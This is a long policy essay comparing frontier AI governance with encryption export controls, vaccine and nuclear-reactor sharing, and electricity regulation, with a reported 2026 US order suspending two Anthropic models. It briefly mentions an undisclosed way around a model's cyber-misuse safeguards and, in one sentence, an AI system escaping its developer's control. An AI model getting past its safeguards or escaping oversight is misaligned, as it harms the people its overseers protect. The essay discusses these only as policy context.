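Governments tried again with a different kind of software in December 2013. About 40 countries coordinate their export controls on weapons and dual-use goods through the Wassenaar Arrangement. In response to reports that European companies were selling spyware to governments that used it against dissidents, these countries agreed to control "intrusion software". The new rules covered the tools for creating, delivering and operating such software, and the technology for developing it.

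Security researchers use much of the same knowledge to find flaws and fix them. When the US Commerce Department published draft rules in May 2015, researchers objected that a company might need a licence to discuss a flaw with its own staff abroad. The department abandoned the draft. In 2017 the Wassenaar countries exempted people who report flaws or respond to attacks. The American rules took effect in March 2022, more than eight years after the original agreement.

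Licensing did give governments some power over companies they could identify, but only if they were willing to refuse licences. In 2016, Italy withdrew the general licence that had let the spyware maker Hacking Team sell to many countries. But Israel, which is outside the Arrangement and runs its own licensing system, allowed NSO Group to sell its Pegasus spyware to governments that used it against journalists.

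### The order against Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of one underlying model (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). Claude Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer, and only a small number of trusted organisations could use it, to defend computer systems.

At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department requiring it to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, including those who lived in the United States or worked for the company. The law firm HSF Kramer reports that Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply. The company could not reliably check its users' nationality in that time, so it shut down both models for everyone. Its older models stayed available.

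The government acted because it had learned of a way around Fable's safeguards against misuse in cyberattacks. The government and Anthropic disagreed about how serious this was. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, cites David Sacks, who said that the weakness allowed the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that Anthropic had refused officials' request to fix it or withdraw the model.

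Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) called the finding narrow and said that other public models could do the same things. Anthropic argued that applying this standard to every company would stop nearly all releases of frontier models. The company later reported that several weaker models, including a Chinese one, had reproduced the results. It published far more evidence than the government did, though it had a large commercial interest in being right.

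On 23 June Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order. Three days later the Commerce Department let selected organisations use Mythos again. Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that there were more than 100, all American companies or federal agencies. The department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable returned worldwide the next day.

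In exchange, Anthropic promised to tell the government about malicious activity, to search for security risks and deal with them, and to help write standards for later models, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. Anthropic also added a filter that it says blocks the reported method in over 99% of cases but also flags more harmless requests.

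Trump's order of 2 June made review before release voluntary. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* argues that the Commerce Department imposed a compulsory review ten days later, with less process than the voluntary system and no published criteria. In late June, OpenAI limited the first release of its GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners at the government's request.

### Hosted software and copied software

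TechCrunch, a technology news site, argued that month that export controls could not work on models like Mythos, citing PGP as a precedent. A reader on the forum Hacker News replied that PGP, a small program that ran on the user's own computer, was not remotely comparable.

The reader had a point. Once people had downloaded PGP, neither Zimmermann nor the government could switch it off. Fable is hosted on computers the developer controls, and users only send requests and receive answers, so Anthropic could cut off all of them within hours. The June order stopped people from using Fable, which the government never managed with PGP.

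AI is closer to PGP when someone other than the developer has a copy:

| Form of the software | What the other person has | What the developer can do afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted model | Answers to requests | End access for some users or for everyone |
| Distilled copy | A new model with part of the original's ability | Close the accounts that collected the answers |
| Stolen weights | The whole model | Nothing about the copy |
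| Open weights | The whole model, with freedom to change it | Stop publishing new versions |
| PGP | The whole program | Nothing about the copy |

PGP ran on any home computer, but the largest AI models need expensive chips. A government that cannot recall openly released weights may therefore still be able to limit who runs them at scale.

Export law fits software that is handed over to users much better than software they use remotely. Rozenshtein calls model weights the cleanest fit, because they are the technology itself and a developer can transfer them. A user of a hosted model never receives the weights. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) points out that the Commerce Department advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software was not an export. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill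 to extend the controls to remote access, which suggests that the department did not already have that power.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues against one possible government reply, that distillation makes access almost as good as a copy. Engineers can, with effort, work out a program's source code from the version that a computer runs, yet the rules do not treat giving that version to a foreigner in the United States as an export. The government therefore currently has the weakest legal authority over the kind of software it can most easily shut down. The legal question is still open, however, and Forecast International's *Echoes of Export Control Past* (2026) warns that courts give the government considerable leeway on national security.

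China proposed the opposite approach in October 2026. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), its draft controls cover 23 AI technologies and apply when a company deploys abroad a model that contains them, but not to access through websites, apps and programming interfaces. The draft also exempts technology that is already public through open-source releases or academic papers (Xinhua's *China mulls banning, restricting export of some AI, biomedicine, photovoltaic technologies* (2026)). It avoids the American mistake of the 1990s by not trying to control code that anyone can already download. But a company could escape the controls by publishing a model first, unless the government stops it.

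The United States has moved away from controlling AI model weights. In November 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) formally repealed a Biden administration rule that would have covered them but that the government had never enforced.

### Does denying access help?

Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) argue in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations of the U.S. AI*, published by Lawfare, that denying foreigners access fails even when the government can enforce it, because they will turn to other suppliers. The day after the June order, the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, and advertised it as free of borders. On OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to many models, Chinese open-weight models accounted for under 2% of traffic in late 2024 and about 61% of usage among the top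 models in 2026.

They also expect the controls to hurt American laboratories. Up to 70% of technical staff at the leading laboratories were born abroad. The order did not cover the many who are now citizens or permanent residents, but it still shut some engineers out of the models they were supposed to fix.

These figures show that customers have alternatives, but not that the June order created them. Z.ai must have finished its model before the order, and most of the growth on OpenRouter came earlier, when Chinese models were already much cheaper. The alternatives also matter less if they are weaker. A company that needs help with its accounts can accept a slightly worse model, but a government worried about cyberattacks cares about what the best model can do that the others can't.

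William Reinsch, who once ran export controls at the Commerce Department, gives a better defence of them in CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma*, though he is not enthusiastic about them. He lists encryption among the technologies for which strict American controls encouraged buyers to look elsewhere. But he thinks leaks did less damage when the United States had no hostile competitor close behind it. China is now close behind in AI, so a leak could matter a great deal. He concludes that controlling too much and controlling too little both fail, and that it is better to innovate faster.

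The case for controls is stronger than his conclusion suggests, because a model that is very good at breaking into computers can do direct damage, whereas encryption mainly protects its users by making their messages harder for others to read. Even a short delay could be worth having if defenders use the time to repair their systems. If nobody stole the weights, a control on a hosted model could plausibly last the six to 18 months that Anthropic expected others to need to match the first Mythos model.

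The June order was badly designed for that purpose. CEPA, a research centre on US-European relations, points out that the order hurt the people defending computer systems. They lost Mythos along with everyone else, and the selected American organisations waited two weeks to get it back.

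## Vaccines, reactors and other scarce goods: who is given access

Most people who defend computer systems had no access to Mythos even before the June order. In April 2026 Anthropic gave the first version to about 50 organisations it had chosen. A foreign hospital or central bank that wanted to search its systems for the same kinds of flaws had to wait.

Some people compare frontier models to goods that only a few countries or companies had at first, such as COVID-19 vaccines in 2021 and nuclear reactors in the 1950s. If the best AI protects hospitals and speeds up research, countries without it will suffer while they wait, and a few companies and governments will decide how long they wait. On this view, governments should agree on how to share AI before the shortage becomes severe, because the holders of a scarce good have little reason to negotiate afterwards.

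*The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology* (Gabriel and Kasirzadeh, 2026) argues that everyone in the world has a moral claim to benefit from advanced technology. It contrasts two inventions. In the early 1600s, a family of London barber-surgeons developed forceps for difficult births, then kept them secret for more than a century to protect its business. In 1959, a Volvo engineer invented the three-point seat belt, and the company let other carmakers use the patent without paying. The belt has saved an estimated 250,000 to 350,000 lives in the United States alone.

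One of Gabriel and Kasirzadeh's arguments is that human rights give people a claim to a technology if it is the only way, or the best practical way, to meet their basic needs. They concede that AI is not yet necessary in most such cases, and that the claim weakens once people's basic needs are met. The argument therefore supports a poor clinic's claim to a useful model more strongly than it supports giving every government the newest one.

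### Three causes of scarcity

A good can be scarce because nobody can make enough of it, because a patent or a secret stops others from making it, or because its owners hold it back. Each of these causes has a different remedy.

HIV drugs were scarce in poor countries because of patents. In 2000, a year's combination treatment cost more than $10,000 per patient. In 2001, the Indian company Cipla offered a copy for $350, which showed that manufacturing costs did not explain the price. Later that year, trade ministers meeting in Doha confirmed that governments could license other companies to make a patented medicine without the owner's consent. *Legal Paradigms and the Politics of Global COVID-19 Vaccine Access* (Sun and Sunder, 2024) cites this as a precedent for sharing vaccine technology.

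| Good | Limited supply | Patent or secrecy | Decision to withhold |
|---|---|---|---|
| HIV drugs, around 2000 | No | Patents | No |
| COVID-19 vaccines, 2021 | Factories could not meet demand | Patents and unpublished manufacturing methods | Export bans and unused reservations |
| Reactor technology, early 1950s | Few countries could enrich uranium | Much of the knowledge was classified | American law restricted sharing |
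| Frontier models, 2026 | Every request uses computing time | Developers keep weights and methods secret | Developers restrict the most dangerous abilities |

All three causes apply to frontier models, so removing one may not help much. More data centres could make Mythos cheaper to run, but Anthropic would still restrict who can buy it. If Anthropic published the weights, a small hospital would still need expensive chips to run them.

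### COVAX and the vaccine queue

COVAX tried to arrange fair shares of COVID-19 vaccines before any vaccine had passed its trials. It was based at Gavi, an alliance that helps poorer countries buy vaccines. Its target was 2 billion doses by the end of 2021, enough for the 20% of people at highest risk in every participating country. Richer countries could also buy through COVAX, paying in advance for a share of whichever vaccines worked so that they would not have to guess which ones would.

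COVAX delivered less than half its target in 2021 and reached 1 billion doses only in January 2022. A year after the first vaccines appeared, health services worldwide had given 9 billion doses, of which 1% went to low-income countries. In Western Europe 72% of people were fully vaccinated, compared with 4% in Western Africa.

COVAX had $9.6 billion in pledges by June 2021, although the money came slowly. Its larger problem was that rich countries had already reserved the doses. They ordered more than 7 billion for 1.2 billion people. Ordering several vaccines was sensible at first, because nobody knew which would work. By the middle of 2021 several had worked, but few governments gave up their priority for delivery.

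Sun and Sunder think this was predictable. Political leaders answer to voters at home, and COVAX did not legally require governments or companies to share. Pfizer agreed to sell COVAX less than 2% of its supply. COVAX also relied heavily on one Indian manufacturer, and when infections surged in India in March 2021, the Indian government stopped exports.

Their preferred remedy was to make companies share their technology so that each region could produce its own vaccine. That would not have required any government to put foreigners ahead of its own voters. They are probably right about the politics, but production might still have taken a long time. Moderna promised in October 2020 not to enforce its COVID-19 patents during the pandemic, yet no other company brought a copy of its vaccine to market in 2021. Manufacturers also needed practical knowledge that the patents did not contain.

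A voluntary promise to share frontier AI could fail for the same political reason. A government that expects a wave of AI-assisted attacks will want to protect its own power stations first. The US government has already asked for first access. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* points out that the government's voluntary review comes before any other trusted partner gets a model.

### Atoms for Peace

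Reactors were a harder case than vaccines because they could help a country build a bomb. In his Atoms for Peace speech of 8 December 1953, President Eisenhower proposed spreading the civilian uses of atomic energy. Congress relaxed the secrecy law the next year, and the United States began offering research reactors, fuel and training. A typical early agreement let a country lease up to 6 kg of uranium-235, in fuel enriched to no more than 20%. The country had to use it peacefully, admit American inspectors and return the spent fuel.

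India got a reactor on looser terms. Canada agreed to supply it in 1956, and the United States supplied the heavy water. This allowed the reactor to run on natural uranium, which India could produce itself. India promised to use the reactor for peaceful purposes, but neither supplier secured the right to inspect it. American laboratories trained Indian scientists, and Western governments published methods for extracting plutonium from spent fuel. In May 1974 India exploded a nuclear device containing plutonium from the Canadian reactor and called the test a peaceful nuclear explosion.

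Canada ended its nuclear cooperation with India, and the main exporting countries began to coordinate their conditions of sale. The Indian test shows that it matters what a country can still do after it breaks its promise. India could keep its reactor running by itself, while a country with leased fuel would soon have needed more from its supplier. Most countries that accepted civilian nuclear help never built a bomb, however, so the test does not show that sharing always fails.

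A hosted model is like leased fuel because the developer can switch it off. Handing over the weights is closer to what Canada did, if the recipient has enough chips to run them.

### Proposals for sharing AI

*Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) adapts Eisenhower's bargain. The United States and its allies would regulate their own frontier developers and share the benefits of safe AI, especially with countries that would otherwise gain little. They would also deny advanced chips and large-scale cloud computing to countries that refused to join. The benefits would compensate members for accepting the rules, and could include subsidised access, reserved computing capacity, training or cash. O'Keefe wants the receiving countries to help design the scheme from the start, because some of them feel that the IAEA's assistance programmes fell short of their promises.

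O'Keefe also warns that a badly designed scheme could let a country leave the agreement and keep the chips and weights. That is close to what happened with India's reactor. He admits that the uranium comparison is weaker on another point, because AI chips have far more harmless uses than highly enriched uranium, so a country denied them loses much more.

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) proposes a Frontier AI Collaborative, based partly on the example of vaccines. It would pool money from governments and aid programmes, buy or develop suitable AI models, and adapt them to languages and needs that companies neglect. It could also offer its models to countries as a reward for joining a safety agreement. Ho and colleagues are unsure that it would be the best way to help poor countries, which may lack the infrastructure and trained staff to use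 AI even with access.

Gavi, cited as a precedent, is a better model for sharing older AI than for sharing the newest. Since 2000 it has helped vaccinate more than a billion children, largely with vaccines that rich countries had already used for years. Sharing the newest AI would be more like the work of COVAX, which had to compete with rich countries for new Covid-19 vaccines.

A country can gain from AI without having a model. In *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, Clare, Manning and Dennis distinguish between sharing the resources for building AI, access to finished systems, and the profits. Recipients can use profits the most flexibly, and sharing them carries little risk of spreading dangerous technology. But companies may refuse to give them up, and a country that receives only money gains no say in how AI develops.

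Some countries could instead build models together. An AMC Insights proposal (2026) suggests that Sweden could contribute low-carbon electricity and researchers while other members supplied more of the chips. Members would have guaranteed access to the models and some influence over their training. That access would be less useful if their models were well behind the American ones.

### The restricted releases of 2026

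Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company withheld it from the public because it could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. Anthropic gave access to eleven named partners, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It offered them up to $100 million in free use.

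On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries. It mostly chose organisations whose software, if compromised, could be used to harm more than 100 million people. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) also estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools, but only about 200 organisations had access to Mythos at that point.

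OpenAI made a similar choice on 7 May with GPT-5.5-Cyber, a restricted model. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) describes three levels of access. Ordinary users got GPT-5.5 with standard safeguards. Vetted defenders got the same model with fewer refusals. A smaller group who needed to carry out authorised test attacks could use GPT-5.5-Cyber. OpenAI had trained the restricted model mainly to refuse less, and did not expect it to be much more capable than the public one.

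In September OpenAI restricted the strongest cybersecurity features of its next major model, Astra, to a small group of testers while it prepared to release the rest broadly. It acknowledged that the restriction would prevent some legitimate defensive work (Fried, 2026, *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber capabilities*).

Anthropic likewise still offers one underlying model in two versions, the restricted Mythos and the more heavily safeguarded Fable, according to its *Claude Mythos 5.2*. An AI company can sell a model to everyone and keep a few of its abilities for customers it has checked. Vaccine makers could not divide access this way in 2021, because a person either got a dose or did not.

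### Will access stay selective?

In May 2026 Leicht, in *Cut Off*, argued that these releases were the start of a lasting change. He gave three reasons.

The first is security. Developers will restrict access to models that could help criminals. They will also restrict access to prevent distillation, because they cannot recover their research costs if a rival copies each model within six months.

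The second is compute. A software company can sell another copy of a program at almost no cost, but every request to an AI model uses chips that could serve another customer. A country that offers to become a customer therefore has less bargaining power than it would with ordinary software.

The third is the interest of the US government. An intelligence agency might prefer to exploit newly found flaws before others fix them, and a president might withhold AI to win a trade dispute. Leicht expects American security agencies to get new models first, then trusted American companies, and then customers who pass strict checks. Everyone else would wait months and might get only a limited product.

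Later events support him on security and government interest. Astra's restrictions followed the pattern he predicted. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) points out that the June export directive cut off cybersecurity defenders in partner countries as well as potential enemies.

His argument about compute has held up less well. Leicht accepted that old abilities would become cheap, but expected each new frontier model to cost more than the last. Once their free use ran out, participants paid $25 per million input tokens (short pieces of text) and $125 per million output tokens for Mythos Preview. By November the more capable Mythos 5.2 cost $8 and $40, 68% less. Price per token is an imperfect measure, because a newer model may use more tokens on a task and a company may sell below cost. Still, the fall suggests that vetting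 now keeps more organisations away from Mythos than price does.

### Where the vaccine comparison breaks down

A patent can keep a medicine expensive for many years, but last year's AI abilities quickly become cheap. Rival developers also release substitutes, including slightly weaker models that anyone can download, which was impossible with vaccines in 2021. On 24 April 2026, less than three weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos, the Chinese company DeepSeek released two open-weight V4 models, according to ORF Middle East.

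Waiting a year for a new AI model does little harm if an older one is good enough for the task, as it would be for a clinic that wants to translate leaflets. The wait can do more harm to a bank under attack from someone with a newer model, or to a company whose competitors have better AI. The comparison with vaccines is strongest for cybersecurity and other contests, where a user's needs depend on what an opponent has.

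Even in cybersecurity, people can benefit from a model they never use. If one of Anthropic's partners uses a model to find and fix a flaw in Linux, the update protects everyone who installs it. That is a good reason to give early access to the maintainers of widely used software, much as governments vaccinated health workers first. But those updates don't fix flaws in the software a water company in a poor country has built for itself, if nobody has checked it.

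### Sharing and danger

The main objection to wider access is that it also increases the risk of misuse. A vaccine is useless as a weapon, but a model that finds flaws for defenders can also find them for attackers. Ho and colleagues accept that their Collaborative would face this problem, particularly if it used powerful general models to protect its members. Each new organisation with access also adds staff who might misuse the model and accounts that attackers could steal.

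Ho and colleagues suggest strictly limiting the movement of weights and excluding countries that are likely to use AI aggressively. A scheme could also share narrower defensive tools, which Clare and colleagues think carry fewer risks than some other forms of sharing. A developer that hosts the model can also watch for misuse and close accounts. These measures make sharing much safer than handing over weights, though they depend on the host noticing misuse in time.

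The arrangements that give a supplier the most control over misuse also leave the recipient dependent on the supplier, which can cut off access for other reasons. For example, the United States agreed in 1963 to supply India's nuclear power station at Tarapur with fuel for 30 years. An American law of 1978 required wider inspections, which India refused. The United States stopped supplying the fuel, and France took over in the early 1980s.

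Leicht proposes that allies offer cheap electricity to American data centres in exchange for guaranteed access to frontier models. A company that broke the agreement would lose electricity to a data centre it had paid for. This would deter a company, but would probably deter Washington less. Leicht expects the companies to lobby against any government order that puts their investments at risk, but Anthropic complied with the June order by shutting down two models for everyone.

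*Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) concludes that most countries cannot fully replace American AI with their own. It recommends combining negotiated guarantees with shared regional computing, open-weight models and better basic security. An open-weight model on a country's own computers may be less capable than the best hosted one, but no foreign company or government can switch it off.

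## Electricity and the Industrial Revolution: a technology too general to control

People who compare AI to electricity or steam power expect it to stop being scarce and become ordinary infrastructure that many firms supply and every trade uses. Governments wrote separate rules for house wiring, railways and power companies, rather than one set of rules for every use of electricity. In the same way, medical regulators could deal with AI that reads X-rays and bank regulators with AI that approves loans, much as Horowitz and Kahn recommend in AI Frontiers.

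The argument for governing AI use by use is that harm depends on how it is used. A rule strict enough for software that breaks into hospital networks would be absurd for software that translates leaflets. Regulators of aircraft or medicines also already know what tends to go wrong with them.

### Is AI a general-purpose technology?

The economists Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg gave general-purpose technologies their usual definition in the 1990s. Such a technology has three marks:

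- It keeps improving for a long time.
- Many parts of the economy can use it.
- It leads people to invent or redesign other things, which makes it more useful still.

AI clearly has the first mark. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel estimates in *The most important question nobody's asking about AI* (2026) that the cost of a given level of AI ability falls about tenfold a year. At that rate, a job that costs $1,000 today would cost about $10 in two years.

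AI also has a very wide range of uses, though many people use it only lightly. OpenAI's engineers have worked with the tractor maker John Deere to advise farmers about pesticides. According to Prospect, the Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital, uses more than 250 AI models, mainly in radiology. Yet it has 55% more radiologists than in 2016, when Geoffrey Hinton said people should stop training radiologists. The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor warn against confusing access with use. They point out in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) that ChatGPT's "thinking" models had been available for almost a year before GPT-5, but fewer than 1% of users chose them on any given day. GPT-5 raised that share sharply by choosing such models automatically.

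Patel's example of surveillance illustrates the third mark and shows that the inventions a general-purpose technology encourages can be harmful. The United States has about 100 million security cameras, and no agency has enough staff to watch them all. Patel calculates that an AI model could examine one frame from every camera every ten seconds for about $30 billion a year, and for far less as prices fall. This would make the existing cameras much more useful to a government.

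### Why Japan did not overtake the United States

In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that great powers rose by spreading general-purpose technologies through their economies faster than their rivals did, whether or not they had invented the technologies. His argument challenges the older view that a country gets ahead by dominating the newest industries.

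One of his cases is Japan, which American policymakers in the 1980s feared would become the leading economic power through its strength in consumer electronics and semiconductors (Wellisz 2024, *Tomorrow's Electricity*). Dominating new industries was not enough for Japan to overtake the United States. American firms put computers to work sooner and in more parts of the economy, while computers changed Japan's service industries much less. American productivity surged in the 1990s and Japan fell further behind.

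Ding attributes the difference largely to education. A few inventors can make a breakthrough, but using it throughout an economy takes many competent engineers. American universities created computer science degrees and trained many ordinary software engineers, who could adapt computers to the needs of a bank or a shop.

In *Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2025), Drezner, Wei and colleagues debate Ding's book with him. One of them, David Kang, thinks Japan was too small to catch up with the United States. Ding replies that in the early 1990s Japan's output per person reached about 85% of the American level and its total output 71%. Those figures must use different ways of converting yen into dollars, because Japan had about half as many people as the United States, so 85% of the output per person would make its economy only about 43% as large. Kang therefore has a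 point about total size, but a small population does not explain why Japan's productivity stopped catching up, which is the question Ding set out to answer.

If AI follows the same pattern, a country could train the best model and gain little from it because its firms and hospitals did not know how to use it. A rival with slightly older models but more people trained to use them could gain more. Ding told The Wire China that political leaders are focused on the wrong things in the AI race. He thinks the United States is well placed to spread AI, and that it would harm itself by turning away Chinese students who could join its AI workforce.

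This weakens the economic case for racing more than the military one. Ding studied changes in productivity over decades, whereas Aschenbrenner fears a weapon that could settle a conflict within a year or two. Drezner also objects that we can recognise general-purpose technologies only in hindsight. Ding answers that researchers can get an early indication by counting how many kinds of patent mention a technology.

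Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen ask whether AI differs from earlier technologies because it can replace workers quickly and so drive its own spread. If AI can do the work of the engineers who adapt it to each business, a shortage of engineers will matter less. The country with the best models might then also spread them fastest, which under Ding's theory would be a reason to race.

### AI as normal technology

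Narayanan and Kapoor gave the electricity comparison its best-known form in April 2025, in the essay *AI as Normal Technology*. By "normal" they mean that people and institutions will decide how AI changes society, and that this will take time even if the technology improves quickly. They count electricity and the internet as normal too, so the word does not imply that AI is unimportant.

They divide the process into four stages: researchers develop a method, companies turn it into products, the first users learn to work with those products, and organisations and laws adapt. In *AI as Normal Technology*, slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan gives the example of language models. Companies built them into code editors, which individuals now use to make simple apps of their own.

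Electricity shows how long the last stage can take. Edison opened his first American power station for the public in 1882. According to the economic historian Paul David, electric motors still supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories in 1899, and didn't reach about half until around 1920. Many early factories replaced one big steam engine with one big electric motor and kept the old shafts and belts. The large gains came after owners gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the whole building.

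Narayanan and Kapoor draw two conclusions, and a reader can accept one without the other. The first is that AI will change the economy gradually. The second is about safety policy. They argue that harm occurs when people deploy AI, so governments should concentrate on that stage and build resilience, meaning defences across society that limit the damage whoever has the technology. For instance, a government could help software maintainers find and fix flaws sooner to protect against cyberattacks.

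In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, the journalist Derek Thompson (2026) asks whether AI is normal in this sense. He finds the framework useful for economics but is not persuaded about safety. Narayanan and Kapoor answer him in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*. They call nonproliferation, the attempt to stop dangerous AI from spreading, brittle because it relies on a single chokepoint. They warn that governments that do not invest in resilience now may later have to take harsher, less effective measures.

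The argument is convincing for dangers that defenders have time to prepare for. It is less convincing for a developer's internal use of a model or the theft of a model's weights, because both can arise before the public adopts AI. The argument also allows more law than its name suggests. A reviewer on Jotwell, a website about legal scholarship, noted that it does not oppose laws against harms that AI already causes, such as deepfakes.

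### Could a government take over industrialisation?

Dwarkesh Patel uses the Industrial Revolution to argue against state control of AI. He wrote after the US Department of War declared Anthropic a supply chain risk for refusing to let the military use its models for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons. The commentator Ben Thompson had argued that if a private company developed nuclear weapons and tried to dictate terms to the military, the government would have good reason to destroy the company.

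Patel replies that AI, like industrialisation, has thousands of uses, whereas a nuclear bomb has one. By Ben Thompson's logic, a nineteenth-century government could have seized any factory and ruined any manufacturer that disobeyed it. Industrialisation also produced chemical weapons and aerial bombing, and free societies responded with rules on those weapons. Patel, who repeated the argument in May 2026, wants governments to ban specific destructive uses of AI, such as cyberattacks, and to limit their own use of AI for surveillance. He fears that an AI regulator with power over something as vague as "autonomy risk" could punish a model for refusing an unlawful order.

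The history is more complicated than he suggests. In 1942 the US government stopped the production of civilian cars so that the factories could make weapons. Ten years later, during the Korean War, President Truman seized the country's steel mills, and the Supreme Court ruled that he had no authority to do so. Free societies have taken control of industry in emergencies, but courts and legislatures have limited that control. Bans on use have not always been enough either. A ban on using chemical weapons did not stop countries from making them, so the current treaty relies on inspectors who visit ordinary chemical plants.

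Patel's other reason is that the government can buy from about half a dozen of Anthropic's competitors. He concedes that if one company had an insurmountable lead and could build robot armies, it should not remain in private hands. His disagreement with people who want state control is therefore mostly about whether AI companies will keep competing closely. On his podcast, he and the chip analyst Dylan Patel discussed the prospect that two laboratories would soon control most of the world's compute. Neither would have a monopoly, but a government or customer that both refused would have few other suppliers.

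No company could have withheld electricity from the whole world in this way. The science was public, and anyone with a generator and fuel could produce it. AI developers, by contrast, can keep their best methods secret, and in 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each decided who could use their most dangerous models. Open-weight models weaken that control, although they lack the newest abilities.

### Electricity does not act

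AI agents can already carry out long tasks without a person approving each step, and people use AI to improve AI. A generator, by contrast, has no goals and does not design better generators. Regulating each use separately relies on an identifiable person being responsible for it, as an electrician is for a badly wired house. Responsibility is harder to assign when a model takes a step that neither its developer nor its user intended.

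AI is also easier to distribute than electricity was. Engineers had to run wires to every town, whereas a developer can give a new model to hundreds of millions of people in a day. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that this probably makes adoption slightly faster, but reply that people still have to learn to use the model and organisations have to change. A speaker at a Council on Foreign Relations discussion expected similar delays, because companies must settle who is liable for mistakes and whether customers agree to the use of their data.

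The dispute is sharpest over recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly designs better AI. Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, a forecast of very rapid progress, regards it as central. Narayanan and Kapoor think it would not produce superintelligence, because the main obstacles to building and using powerful AI lie outside the AI itself. For example, American air traffic control still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology, despite the cost, and a more capable model would not remove the reasons for that. They admit that their whole thesis may be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI achieves recursive self-improvement.

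Their reply is strongest for lawful work. A hospital has to wait for approval, training and insurance before it relies on a new model, but a criminal or an AI system that has escaped its developer's control does not. If capabilities improve quickly, these obstacles could delay the benefits more than the attacks.

### A weapon inside a general technology

In *Foreign Policy*, Bhaskar Chakravorti (2026) argues that we should compare AI to nuclear weapons rather than reflexively to electrification or the Industrial Revolution. In his view, AI and nuclear weapons pose similar systemic risks and create a similar need for coordination, and the early years of both have brought brinkmanship, market speculation and inadequate institutions.

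Some of these similarities are not specific to nuclear weapons. Investors speculated wildly on British railways in the 1840s and on American power companies in the 1920s, and institutions were unready for both. Brinkmanship and the need for coordination between states fit the nuclear case much better. They matter for the parts of AI that one country could use to attack another, but they are no reason to control a program that reads X-rays.

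A general technology can include parts that are dangerous enough to need their own controls. Every industry uses chemistry, and Britain did not license chemistry itself when it began to license the manufacture and storage of explosives under a general law in 1875. A government could do something similar with AI if it could separate the dangerous abilities from the rest. Developers partly manage this with models they host, as Anthropic does with Fable and Mythos, but doing so with open weights is much harder because anyone who downloads them can remove the safeguards.

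### What governments did about steam and electricity

By 1848 boiler explosions on American steamboats had killed more than 2,500 people. Congress passed a weak inspection law in 1838 and a much stronger one in 1852, which required pressure tests and licensed engineers. By then, experiments at the Franklin Institute in Philadelphia, partly at government expense, had shown why boilers burst. Deaths from explosions fell, but the law covered passenger steamboats and not factory boilers, which could burst for the same reasons. Because it governed only one use of boilers, factory workers went without comparable protection for half a century. In 1905 a boiler exploded at a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, and killed 58 people. The state then wrote detailed rules, and in 1915 the American Society of Mechanical Engineers published a boiler code that other states adopted.

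Fire insurers did much of the early work on electrical safety. They paid for the fires that bad wiring caused, so they had a reason to prevent them. In 1897 they helped produce the National Electrical Code, which many cities and states later made law. This worked because fires were frequent enough for insurers to learn from them. Insurers would have much more trouble with a kind of AI catastrophe that had never happened before.

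Power companies needed a different kind of rule because few towns had room for several competing sets of wires, so one company could overcharge its customers or refuse to serve them. From 1907 American states set up commissions that controlled prices and obliged companies to serve everyone in their area on fair terms. These rules applied to the supplier, whatever its customers did with the electricity. They are therefore also a precedent for regulating the largest AI developers, particularly if customers come to depend on one or two of them. Even with these commissions, only about one American farm in ten had electricity in the mid-1930s, because companies saw little profit in running lines to the others. The federal government then began to lend money for rural lines.

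No rule for a single use of coal could prevent the harm from its smoke. In December 1952 smoke from London's homes, factories and power stations settled over the city for five days and killed at least 4,000 people. Most of the individual fires were legal and did little damage alone. Parliament passed the Clean Air Act in 1956, more than a century after steam engines had become common. AI could cause harm in the same way if, for example, millions of people came to rely on chatbots for company. A regulator that examined one product at a time might find nothing wrong with any of the chatbots.

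## Can the knowledge be kept secret?

People who compare AI to the atomic bomb often assume that a country can hide its most important methods from rivals for years, while those who compare it to encryption assume that nobody can, because PGP spread abroad soon after its release. Much of AI policy depends on who is right. For example, guarding an AI company like a weapons laboratory would be expensive and achieve little if rivals will find the same methods within months.

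Secrets get out because someone leaks them or someone else makes the same discovery. Guards and background checks can prevent leaks but not independent discovery.

### Fission research, 1939–40

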